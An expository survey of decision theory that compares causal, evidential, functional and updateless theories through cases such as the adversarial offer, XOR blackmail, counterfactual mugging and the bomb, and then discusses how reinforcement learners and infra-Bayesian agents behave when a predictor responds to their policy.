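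The scheme doesn't need a 75% accurate prediction. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at $1.125 or more, while she expects to give away only $0.90. Nor does the seller need to know more than the buyer, since an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to her closed. (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a simplified version of the offer to raise a different problem, about agents that know their own choice in advance.)

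### Paying to avoid the offer

A defender of CDT could object that these losses are only expected, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate an expectation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20.

```
Monday
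├── pay $0.20 ──> no sale on Tuesday; loses $0.20
└── refuse
    └── Tuesday
        ├── buy box 1 or box 2 ──> expected loss $0.25
        └── buy neither ─────────> loses nothing
```

On Monday, the buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and he can't commit to doing otherwise. Since he isn't making Tuesday's choice now, he forecasts its result as any observer would, and expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 on Monday loses less, so he pays, although he could have kept the money by refusing both offers. EDT would also tell him to pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss is caused by what he would do on Tuesday.

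### How causal theorists reply

Some causal theorists may deny that anyone could set up these problems. Neal takes this view of Newcomb insurance, a variant of Newcomb's problem that also involves a sequence of decisions. He argues that only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could set it up, and that CDT would then give a sensible answer once the agent had resolved its indecision. But the adversarial offer requires only that the seller predict slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with a similar structure, and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

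The buyer might instead toss a coin to pick a box, and he would expect to gain money if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But CDT never rates the coin toss above both of the individual boxes, and adding a cent to one box may be enough to break the tie. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose about a dollar, so CDT would tell him to choose without it, and he would again lose money on average.

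Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying a box. His version requires an option to maximise expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent knows what it is choosing. No option meets this condition on Tuesday, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than someone who follows EDT. If she can foresee it, there is no stable answer. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box in that case, or that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. If so, a buyer who knows he is inclined to make a foolish purchase on Tuesday can reasonably pay to prevent it.

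Schwarz finds a case by Dmitri Gallow harder to answer. You choose one of three boxes arranged in a ring and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expected you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose you have taken box A. If she expected you to keep it, A holds nothing and the next box holds $100. If she expected you to swap, A holds the debt and the next box holds nothing. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more, so under CDT you should pay the $60. But she will have foreseen the swap, and you will end up $60 poorer. Someone who follows EDT keeps the box and breaks even. Swapping is ratifiable, so insisting on ratifiable choices doesn't prevent this loss. Schwarz answers that the predictor favours people who follow EDT, as in Newcomb's problem, by putting the debt in the box that a CDT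 follower will take first.

A causal theorist can also argue that an agent's view may reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours committing to one box before the predictor examines the agent and taking both boxes afterwards, because the agent can then no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem but not for the adversarial offer, since nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer evaluates a purchase differently when he is deciding whether to make it.

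A modified version of CDT could have the buyer judge each option by whichever of several sets of credences makes it look worst. He would then refuse both boxes, since each is probably empty according to at least one set, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one of the more promising modifications, but the buyer would no longer be maximising expected utility with a single set of credences.

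### XOR blackmail

Critics of EDT have a matching case, XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"). A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

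Suppose she receives the letter. If she pays, she must have no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she must have termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, while CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. The tickle defence doesn't seem to help EDT here, because the letter connects the termites to the payment itself, not to a craving or inclination she could notice beforehand.

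To see what the habit of paying costs, suppose that 1% of houses have termites.

| What she does if she gets a letter | Cost with no termites (99%) | Cost with termites (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A homeowner who would pay is just as likely to have termites as one who would refuse, but she gets the letter when her house is sound and pays $1,000 for nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the original version of the problem, in which a researcher has read the source code of an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. The bad news in that version is a possible scandal, and the researcher extracts large sums from the agent whenever there is no scandal.

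A defender of EDT can answer that the people who get the letter and pay have sound houses, while those who get it and refuse have termites. One-boxers use the same argument from results. It is weaker here because it counts only people who received a letter, and among all homeowners, those who would refuse are better off.

A defender of EDT can also explain why its advice changes over time. Before any letter arrives, a decision to refuse is no evidence about termites, so EDT recommends that the homeowner commit to refusing if she can. Once she has received the letter, refusing is evidence that she has termites. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be hypocritical to accept this kind of defence for one theory and reject it for the other. Even if the defence is accepted, the homeowner still loses $1,000.

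Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar charge without an outside predictor. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with 90% probability if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will choose the same way each time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the chance is lower, because the light he is looking at may be the rigged one. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although paying affects only what he sees. The argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about memory loss, and on some rival views the chance of torture is no lower if he pays.

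### What the axioms do not protect against

The buyer who pays $0.20 to avoid an offer need not violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He only wants more money on average, and the axioms don't determine which lottery each act would give him. So the general claim that expected utility maximisers cannot be exploited is false. The axioms protect an agent only if its choices are not evidence about states it can't affect.

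Expected utility maximisers also seemed to have an advantage over sophisticated agents that violate independence, because they never had to pay to restrain their later selves. But they may have to when a predictor is involved, as the CDT buyer does when he pays to keep himself from buying a box on Tuesday. An agent that follows EDT will pay in a version of Newcomb's problem where the experimenters will show it what is in the opaque box unless it gives them $1. It knows that after looking it would take both boxes, whatever it saw, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So it pays not to look, although it would do better to keep the dollar, look, and take only the opaque box, if it could.

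Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility maximisation and ignore them after that. It would be equally odd to use the forecast that highly capable machines will not be exploitable in this way. If that forecast is right, it counts against expecting such machines to follow orthodox CDT, at least where others can read their code, and the termite letter counts against expecting them to use EDT to choose one act at a time. An agent that used EDT to choose its whole policy in advance would throw the letter away and refuse the boxes and the $0.20 fee.

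## Judging whole policies instead of single acts

Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent updates its credences on what it has observed and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. This leads the homeowner who follows EDT to pay when the termite letter arrives, although she would have committed beforehand to refusing. Some decision theorists propose that an agent should instead find the best policy, a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and then do what it prescribes.

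### Promises and transparent boxes

Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what an agent can lose by choosing one act at a time. A man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city only if he will withdraw $1,000 and give it to her when they arrive. She can't enforce the payment, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

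Suppose he reaches the city. Under CDT he should keep his money, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. EDT gives the same advice, because he already knows he is safe and paying would indicate only that he will have less money. But if he can foresee this, he can't honestly promise to pay. The expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a man who would pay, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a man who would not.

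Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this with a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher devised, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. If she is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these expected winnings:

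| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent that follows CDT or EDT will rarely see the million, because if it did, it would take both boxes to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

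Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is inconsistent, because in each case someone provides a benefit worth a million dollars only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suggest that people may answer differently because one story makes the money left in a box vivid and the other makes death in the desert vivid, or because the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved his life. Either way, they have little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is framed. But betrayal may be a good reason to treat the cases differently. If keeping his word is worth more than $1,000 to the hitchhiker, he should pay even under CDT.

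Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an agent following either theory would bind itself to leaving the $1,000 if it could do so before the prediction. They infer that it should act as if it had. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself to an act that would otherwise be irrational when the time comes.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on the forum LessWrong in 2009. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued by the time he pays, you pay and get nothing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid on tails. She explains all this, tells you truthfully that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. You don't expect to meet her again.

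If her predictions are perfect, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. But now that you have seen tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability *r*, someone who would pay gets the $10,000 on heads with probability *r*, and someone who would refuse gets it with probability 1 − *r*. Paying is the better policy if

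0.5 × (2r − 1) × 10,000 > 0.5 × 100

which holds whenever *r* is above 0.505.

Commenters on *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, argued about the case. One said that you should keep the $100 because the game is over. Another said that the best rule to adopt before the toss is to be trustworthy, but that the best rule afterwards is to keep the money and become trustworthy only if you expect more such offers. Nesov replied that you could also have adopted the second rule before the toss, as a clause about what to do on tails. This is true, and judged from before the toss, the clause is a bad one. But someone who thinks that only the present position counts can accept all of this and still refuse to pay.

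### Expected utility over policies

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) later in 2009. An agent that follows it computes the expected utility of each policy π from its initial credences:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(π, w)

Here *w* ranges over the possible worlds, P(w) is the agent's initial credence in each, and U(π, w) is the utility of what happens in that world if the agent follows π. The agent finds the best policy and does what it prescribes for the present observation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays because the heads world and the tails world keep equal weight even after it has seen tails, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* points out.

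An updateless agent still uses evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill imagines someone who thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones until she tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He worries that judging by her initial credences would make her choose avocado. Abram Demski replied that a policy can depend on what she learns. "Choose whichever I turn out to like" was better than "always choose avocado" even by her initial credences.

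In ordinary problems like this one, updateless agents behave exactly like agents that update. Suppose that the outcome in each world depends only on the act that the agent performs there, and that the policy does not affect which observation the agent makes. We can then group the worlds by the observation *x*:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) · E(U | x, π(x))

Each term contains only one of the policy's acts, π(x), so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. An agent that updates and then maximises does this. A predictor can prevent this separation. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, and in the transparent boxes problem, the policy affects which observation the agent is likely to make.

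### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results, counting the effects everywhere the procedure runs. If a predictor is accurate because she models how you decide, your procedure is in effect running in two places. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336.

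One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who know that they reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each should defect, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so each ends up with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, each treats her decision as settling what both of them do, so they cooperate. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating, because one person's cooperation is evidence that the other cooperates.

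FDT and EDT disagree about whether the smoker with the harmless habit should smoke. The lesion that causes cancer does not depend on a model of how she decides, so under FDT her chance of having the lesion is the same whatever her decision procedure outputs. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does, but it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does.

If *x* is what the agent has observed, *A* is its act, and F(x) is the output of its decision procedure when the input is *x*, the four rules are:

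| Rule | What the agent chooses | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | An act *a* | E(U given x and A = a) |
| CDT | An act *a* | E(U given x, if an intervention sets A to a) |
| FDT | An output *a* | E(U if an intervention sets F(x) to a) |
| UDT | A policy π | Σ P(w) · U(π, w) |

In the formula for FDT, the agent uses its observation only to determine which output it is choosing, not to rule out worlds. When such an agent sees a million dollars in the transparent box and considers taking both boxes, it imagines a world where the box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in the version of FDT they prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, which matters in some problems with several agents.

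*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* treats choosing policies and reasoning about the output of a fixed computation as separate ideas. An agent can choose policies without reasoning about such outputs if the problem specifies how a predictor responds to each policy, as counterfactual mugging does. FDT requires both, so it needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of these counterfactuals.

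### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT can recommend a choice that the agent knows to be disastrous. In his example, you face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

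Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the bomb, because if your procedure chose the left box, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too and the box would be safe. The four rules give these verdicts in the cases so far:

| Situation | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hitchhiker has reached the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
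| Both transparent boxes are full | Take both | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| The mugger's coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| The left box holds a bomb | Take the right box | Take the right box | Take the left box |

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one with the best result. Taking the bomb, paying the driver and paying the mugger all violate this principle.

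Demski replied that taking the left box is best by the probabilities that define the problem. Someone with that policy dies in one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise pays nothing, while someone with the opposite policy almost always pays $100. The first policy is therefore better unless avoiding that death is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴. He compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that we can score them on the whole process.

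The reply explains how the verdict follows from a consistent standard, but the comparison with the gambler is weak. The gambler has nothing left to decide, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still save their life for $100.

Wei Dai pointed out that MacAskill's story doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction was about what you do when the left box looks safe. The best policy is then to take the left box if it looks safe and the right box if the left one holds a bomb, so UDT recommends paying the $100. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person might reason that the choice matters to them only if they are real, so they should avoid the bomb. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without identifying anyone in them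 as "me". Dai considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not obviously for designing an AI, which need not have selfish values.

### Who does better?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a less exotic case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face anything similar again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because you have already received the demand. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

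Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that agents following FDT end up with more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people are compared. CDT followers do better among people already facing the blackmailer, but FDT followers may do better among all the people she might have targeted, because she leaves most FDT followers alone.

Even the wider comparison does not always favour FDT. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Men in his position who follow CDT have much better lives.

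Yudkowsky and Soares say that any parent would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill thinks this depends on what the parent knows. If the predictor is long dead and the parent can see what is in the daughter's opaque box, the parent should hope that she follows CDT and takes both boxes. The example shows that the claim about FDT's success depends heavily on judging the daughter without knowing what the box contains. That ignorance is natural for someone designing an agent before knowing which problems it will meet, but the agent no longer has it once it has looked in the box.

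Both critics think CDT can account for the appeal of being a reliable cooperator. MacAskill suggests applying it separately to acts and to characters, so that defecting can be the right act even though a cooperative character is the best one to have. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. Suppose two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is at least as good as confessing whatever the twin does, so CDT permits it.

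Demski objects that separating the levels does not remove the tension between them. CDT would often advise an agent to adopt a different procedure for future problems, whereas FDT would advise it to keep the one it has. Schwarz's solution also does not help an agent that wants only money. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions, and proposes treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

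### Which procedure is the predictor running?

Another of MacAskill's objections applies to FDT but not to updateless choice in general. Suppose a foreign calculator works exactly like ours, except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and only then. It is computing the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means here, but the same answers as ours if the convention there is reversed. MacAskill thinks nothing in the two machines determines which description is correct. If he is right, there would be no fact about whether a predictor is running your procedure, and FDT would give no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem.

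A predictor may also succeed without running anything like your decision procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor can beat chance by asking where you come from. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also finds it implausible that the rational choice should suddenly change at some point as a physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor.

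Demski accepts that FDT might recommend taking both boxes against such a crude predictor and does not think this is clearly wrong. A sudden switch is normal in any theory that picks the option with the highest value, since a tiny change can always tip a close comparison. On the calculators, he thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. This reply helps only people who share his view of the mind. He agrees that defining logical counterfactuals is a serious problem, but he doubts that the other theories can avoid it, because a software agent may be able to prove what it will do.

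### Where the initial credences come from

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent's choice depends on the credences it starts with. If they already included the fact that the coin landed tails, the agent would have no reason to pay. Wei Dai's later essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* expresses doubt about whether UDT is on the right track, and several of the problems it lists concern these starting credences.

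One is how an agent should weight the places in the world where it might be. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you wake up alone (heads) or as one of two identical copies (tails). On waking, you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. An updateless agent keeps its credence of 0.5 in tails, but what it will pay depends on how it counts the copies. If it adds their winnings together, a ticket at price *p* is worth buying when

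0.5 × 2 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p > 0

so it will pay up to about 67 cents. If it averages their winnings, it will pay up to 50 cents. Philosophers usually treat this as a dispute about what probability you should give to tails when you wake. Under UDT, it becomes a difference in what agents care about, and Dai asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

Mathematical knowledge raises a similar problem. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If you can calculate the digit, should you still act on the credences you had before calculating it? Dai finds it unclear how to make the obvious version of acting on those earlier credences work. The essay also mentions a population in which most agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. When they meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the CDT agents do better because they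 can defect against partners who cooperate.

### What remains of the coherence arguments

*On The Independence Axiom* quotes a 2022 comment in which Scott Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which it observes something else.

The money pump for independence is an example of what he means. It works only if an agent that learns that one of the first eleven tickets has been drawn then chooses as though the other 89 had never existed. This requirement is called Decision-Tree Separability. An agent that pays the mugger violates it, because the agent pays for the sake of a heads result that did not occur. So anyone who thinks paying the mugger is rational can't consistently use this money pump to show that the Allais choices are irrational.

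*On The Independence Axiom* goes further and treats discarding unrealised branches as formally equivalent to the axiom. Counterfactual mugging shows that they differ. An agent that wants only to maximise its expected money prefers an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 to getting nothing for certain. This preference is consistent with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the agent still satisfies independence even though it has given up the usual argument for it.

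Garrabrant's generalisation about "every argument" seems too broad. The Upfront Money Pump against cyclic preferences uses separability, and an agent that compared whole plans would never choose A− when it could keep A. But if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it can't pick a best plan among the three, so it still needs a ranking without cycles. Wald's complete class theorem takes the scores of whole policies as given and does not address what an agent does after observing something.

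Dai's 2009 essay had raised a related doubt about independence, starting instead from uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In its example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

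Suppose exactly one vaccine works and you don't know which. If both of you press A, there is a 50% chance that at least one of you is protected, and the same is true of B. If both press C, one of you certainly is. But since you don't know whether you are the original, pressing C looks like an even chance of getting A or B. By independence, an even mixture of two equally good options is as good as either, yet C is clearly better, because the value of getting vaccine A depends on what the other person gets. If we instead describe the result for both people, expected utility gives the right answer, but the calculation no longer uses the probability of being the original.

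Nesov suggested in reply that the same thing can happen with any kind of uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist. Each could produce either five units of what it wants or eight units of what the other would have wanted. The expected output for each agent's goals is 2.5 units if each serves itself and four if each serves the other. The agents never meet, but a policy chosen before the toss could benefit both, provided that each can predict what the other would have done.

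Expected utility can therefore still rank policies in these cases. In the vaccine case and in counterfactual mugging, the best choice maximises expected utility calculated with the initial credences, as long as the outcomes describe everything that matters in each world. Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as a form of expected utility maximisation that differs from its rivals only in how the agent imagines the results of its options.

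Garrabrant claims only that an updateless agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility, not that it can't. Such an agent could rank the lotteries its policies lead to in some other way and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest, as Alice and Bob do when they settle on California or Atlanta. The money-pump arguments against this depend on the agent's later choices conflicting with its earlier ones, but an agent that chooses a single policy at the start and follows it makes no later choices that could conflict.

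*On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2012 post in which Benja Fallenstein defended expected utility over complete plans. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive to you, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the plan more attractive. According to Fallenstein, this principle is equivalent to the independence axiom. The principle is appealing, but it assumes that how attractive a plan would be after each result should determine how attractive it is now. An updateless agent has no obvious reason to accept that, since it never re-evaluates its plan after seeing the result.

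## How trained agents behave when they are predicted

An updateless agent compares whole policies before it acts. Most trained agents use a simpler method, reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, keep track of the rewards, and come to favour the actions that have brought the most reward. Reinforcement learning usually relies on an assumption that predictors violate.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

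In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and the action the agent takes, not on how likely the agent was to take it. If the delivery robot takes the short corridor, the floor is equally slippery whether the robot goes that way every day or once a year. This assumption fails if a caretaker decides whether to wax the floor based on the robot's program.

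*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with self-driving cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. They treat the car the same way on both, so the comparison will probably favour careful driving. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that are always careful, people will learn to cut in front of them, and journeys will take longer than in the experiment.

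Bell and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of how value-based learners behave in such environments. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action will bring and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If the situation is always the same, it can update the estimate for an action each time it tries it:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × reward

where η, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest reward.

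In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy, and the probability that it fills the opaque box equals the probability that the agent takes only that box.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
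| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more, because a single act does not change the policy that the predictor responds to. The learner's estimates come to reflect this, so it takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the average payoffs of both choices but leaves the gap between them at 5. The learner therefore moves down the table until it always takes both boxes and earns 5, half of what it could have earned.

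Bell and colleagues proved that a certain kind of learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that uses only actions that are among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. The result applies if the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest, and if its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down. If some other action were better, a learner with accurate estimates would rate it higher and change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

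A learner that stops experimenting can avoid this result. If it stops taking both boxes after a few unlucky tries, its estimate for that action stays too low, and it can keep taking one box and earning 10 indefinitely. It does better because it never finds out that taking both boxes would earn more.

The outcome also depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose it predicts each act with 90% accuracy, including those the learner tries at random. Taking one box then earns 9 on average and taking both earns 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, so the same learner learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this version of the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which unmodified learners adopted the actions with the highest expected utility in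 versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

We can't say that value-based learning simply follows causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT). When the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to a known policy, a single act gives no further evidence about the prediction, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes if it judges one act at a time. The learner loses money because it assigns values to acts instead of policies. Bell and colleagues think this version is more realistic for AI, since someone who has an agent's source code may know the probability of each act without being able to foresee each random choice.

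### Learners that never settle

Every environment in which rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death knows only the probabilities with which the man picks each city. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner almost always takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally experiments, so it can never choose evenly. Whichever city it chooses more often becomes the more dangerous one, so it keeps switching between the two.

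Another common kind, a softmax learner, gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates, at first weakly and then more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If *a* is the probability of going to Aleppo, the two cities are equally good when

10a = 10(1 − a) + 5a

which gives *a* = 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it increased its preference for the better action slowly enough.

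Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never settle on a policy, because their estimates push them away from the only ratifiable one when they get near it. They suspect the same happens in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, learners that mostly took the action they rated highest switched between rock, paper and scissors in phases that grew longer over time.

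These results cover simple value-based learners. Bell and colleagues did not analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in language model training. They also mention that learning the value of each policy as a whole would in principle avoid the problem, though it was unclear how practical this would be.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, evaluates policies rather than acts. It also allows for uncertainty to which an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. Instead of averaging over all its hypotheses, the agent calculates a policy's expected utility under each one and takes the lowest figure. It then chooses the policy for which this figure is highest:

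choose π to maximise min E(U | h, π), taking the minimum over the hypotheses *h*

Choosing the bet with the highest worst-case chance of winning departs from expected utility maximisation. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, so the rule selects red. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the rule selects "black or yellow". People commonly make both choices, and no single set of credences can explain the pair.

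The theory also changes how an agent responds to evidence. When an observation rules out part of a hypothesis, the agent keeps the value it expected from that part as a constant and adds it to the value it can still achieve. It does this to keep its later judgements consistent with its original plan. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best under that hypothesis, but it can affect which hypothesis is the worst case, so the agent's choice can depend on branches that did not happen, contrary to Decision-Tree Separability.

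Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. A predictor with accuracy *R* reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

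q = pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)

The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and an extra $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10R + p(20R − 11)

The expected payoff increases with *p* if 20*R* > 11, or *R* > 0.55. The agent should then always take one box, for an expected $10*R*. Below 0.55, it should always take both, for an expected $11 − $10*R*. At exactly 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of $5.50.

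In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. When the predictor is 90% accurate, for example, that policy earns $9 and taking both boxes earns $2. Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they did not simulate rival agents on this problem. They argue that an agent following CDT would take both boxes, but accept that one following EDT would take one box, so their agent would earn more than the CDT agent but not the EDT agent.

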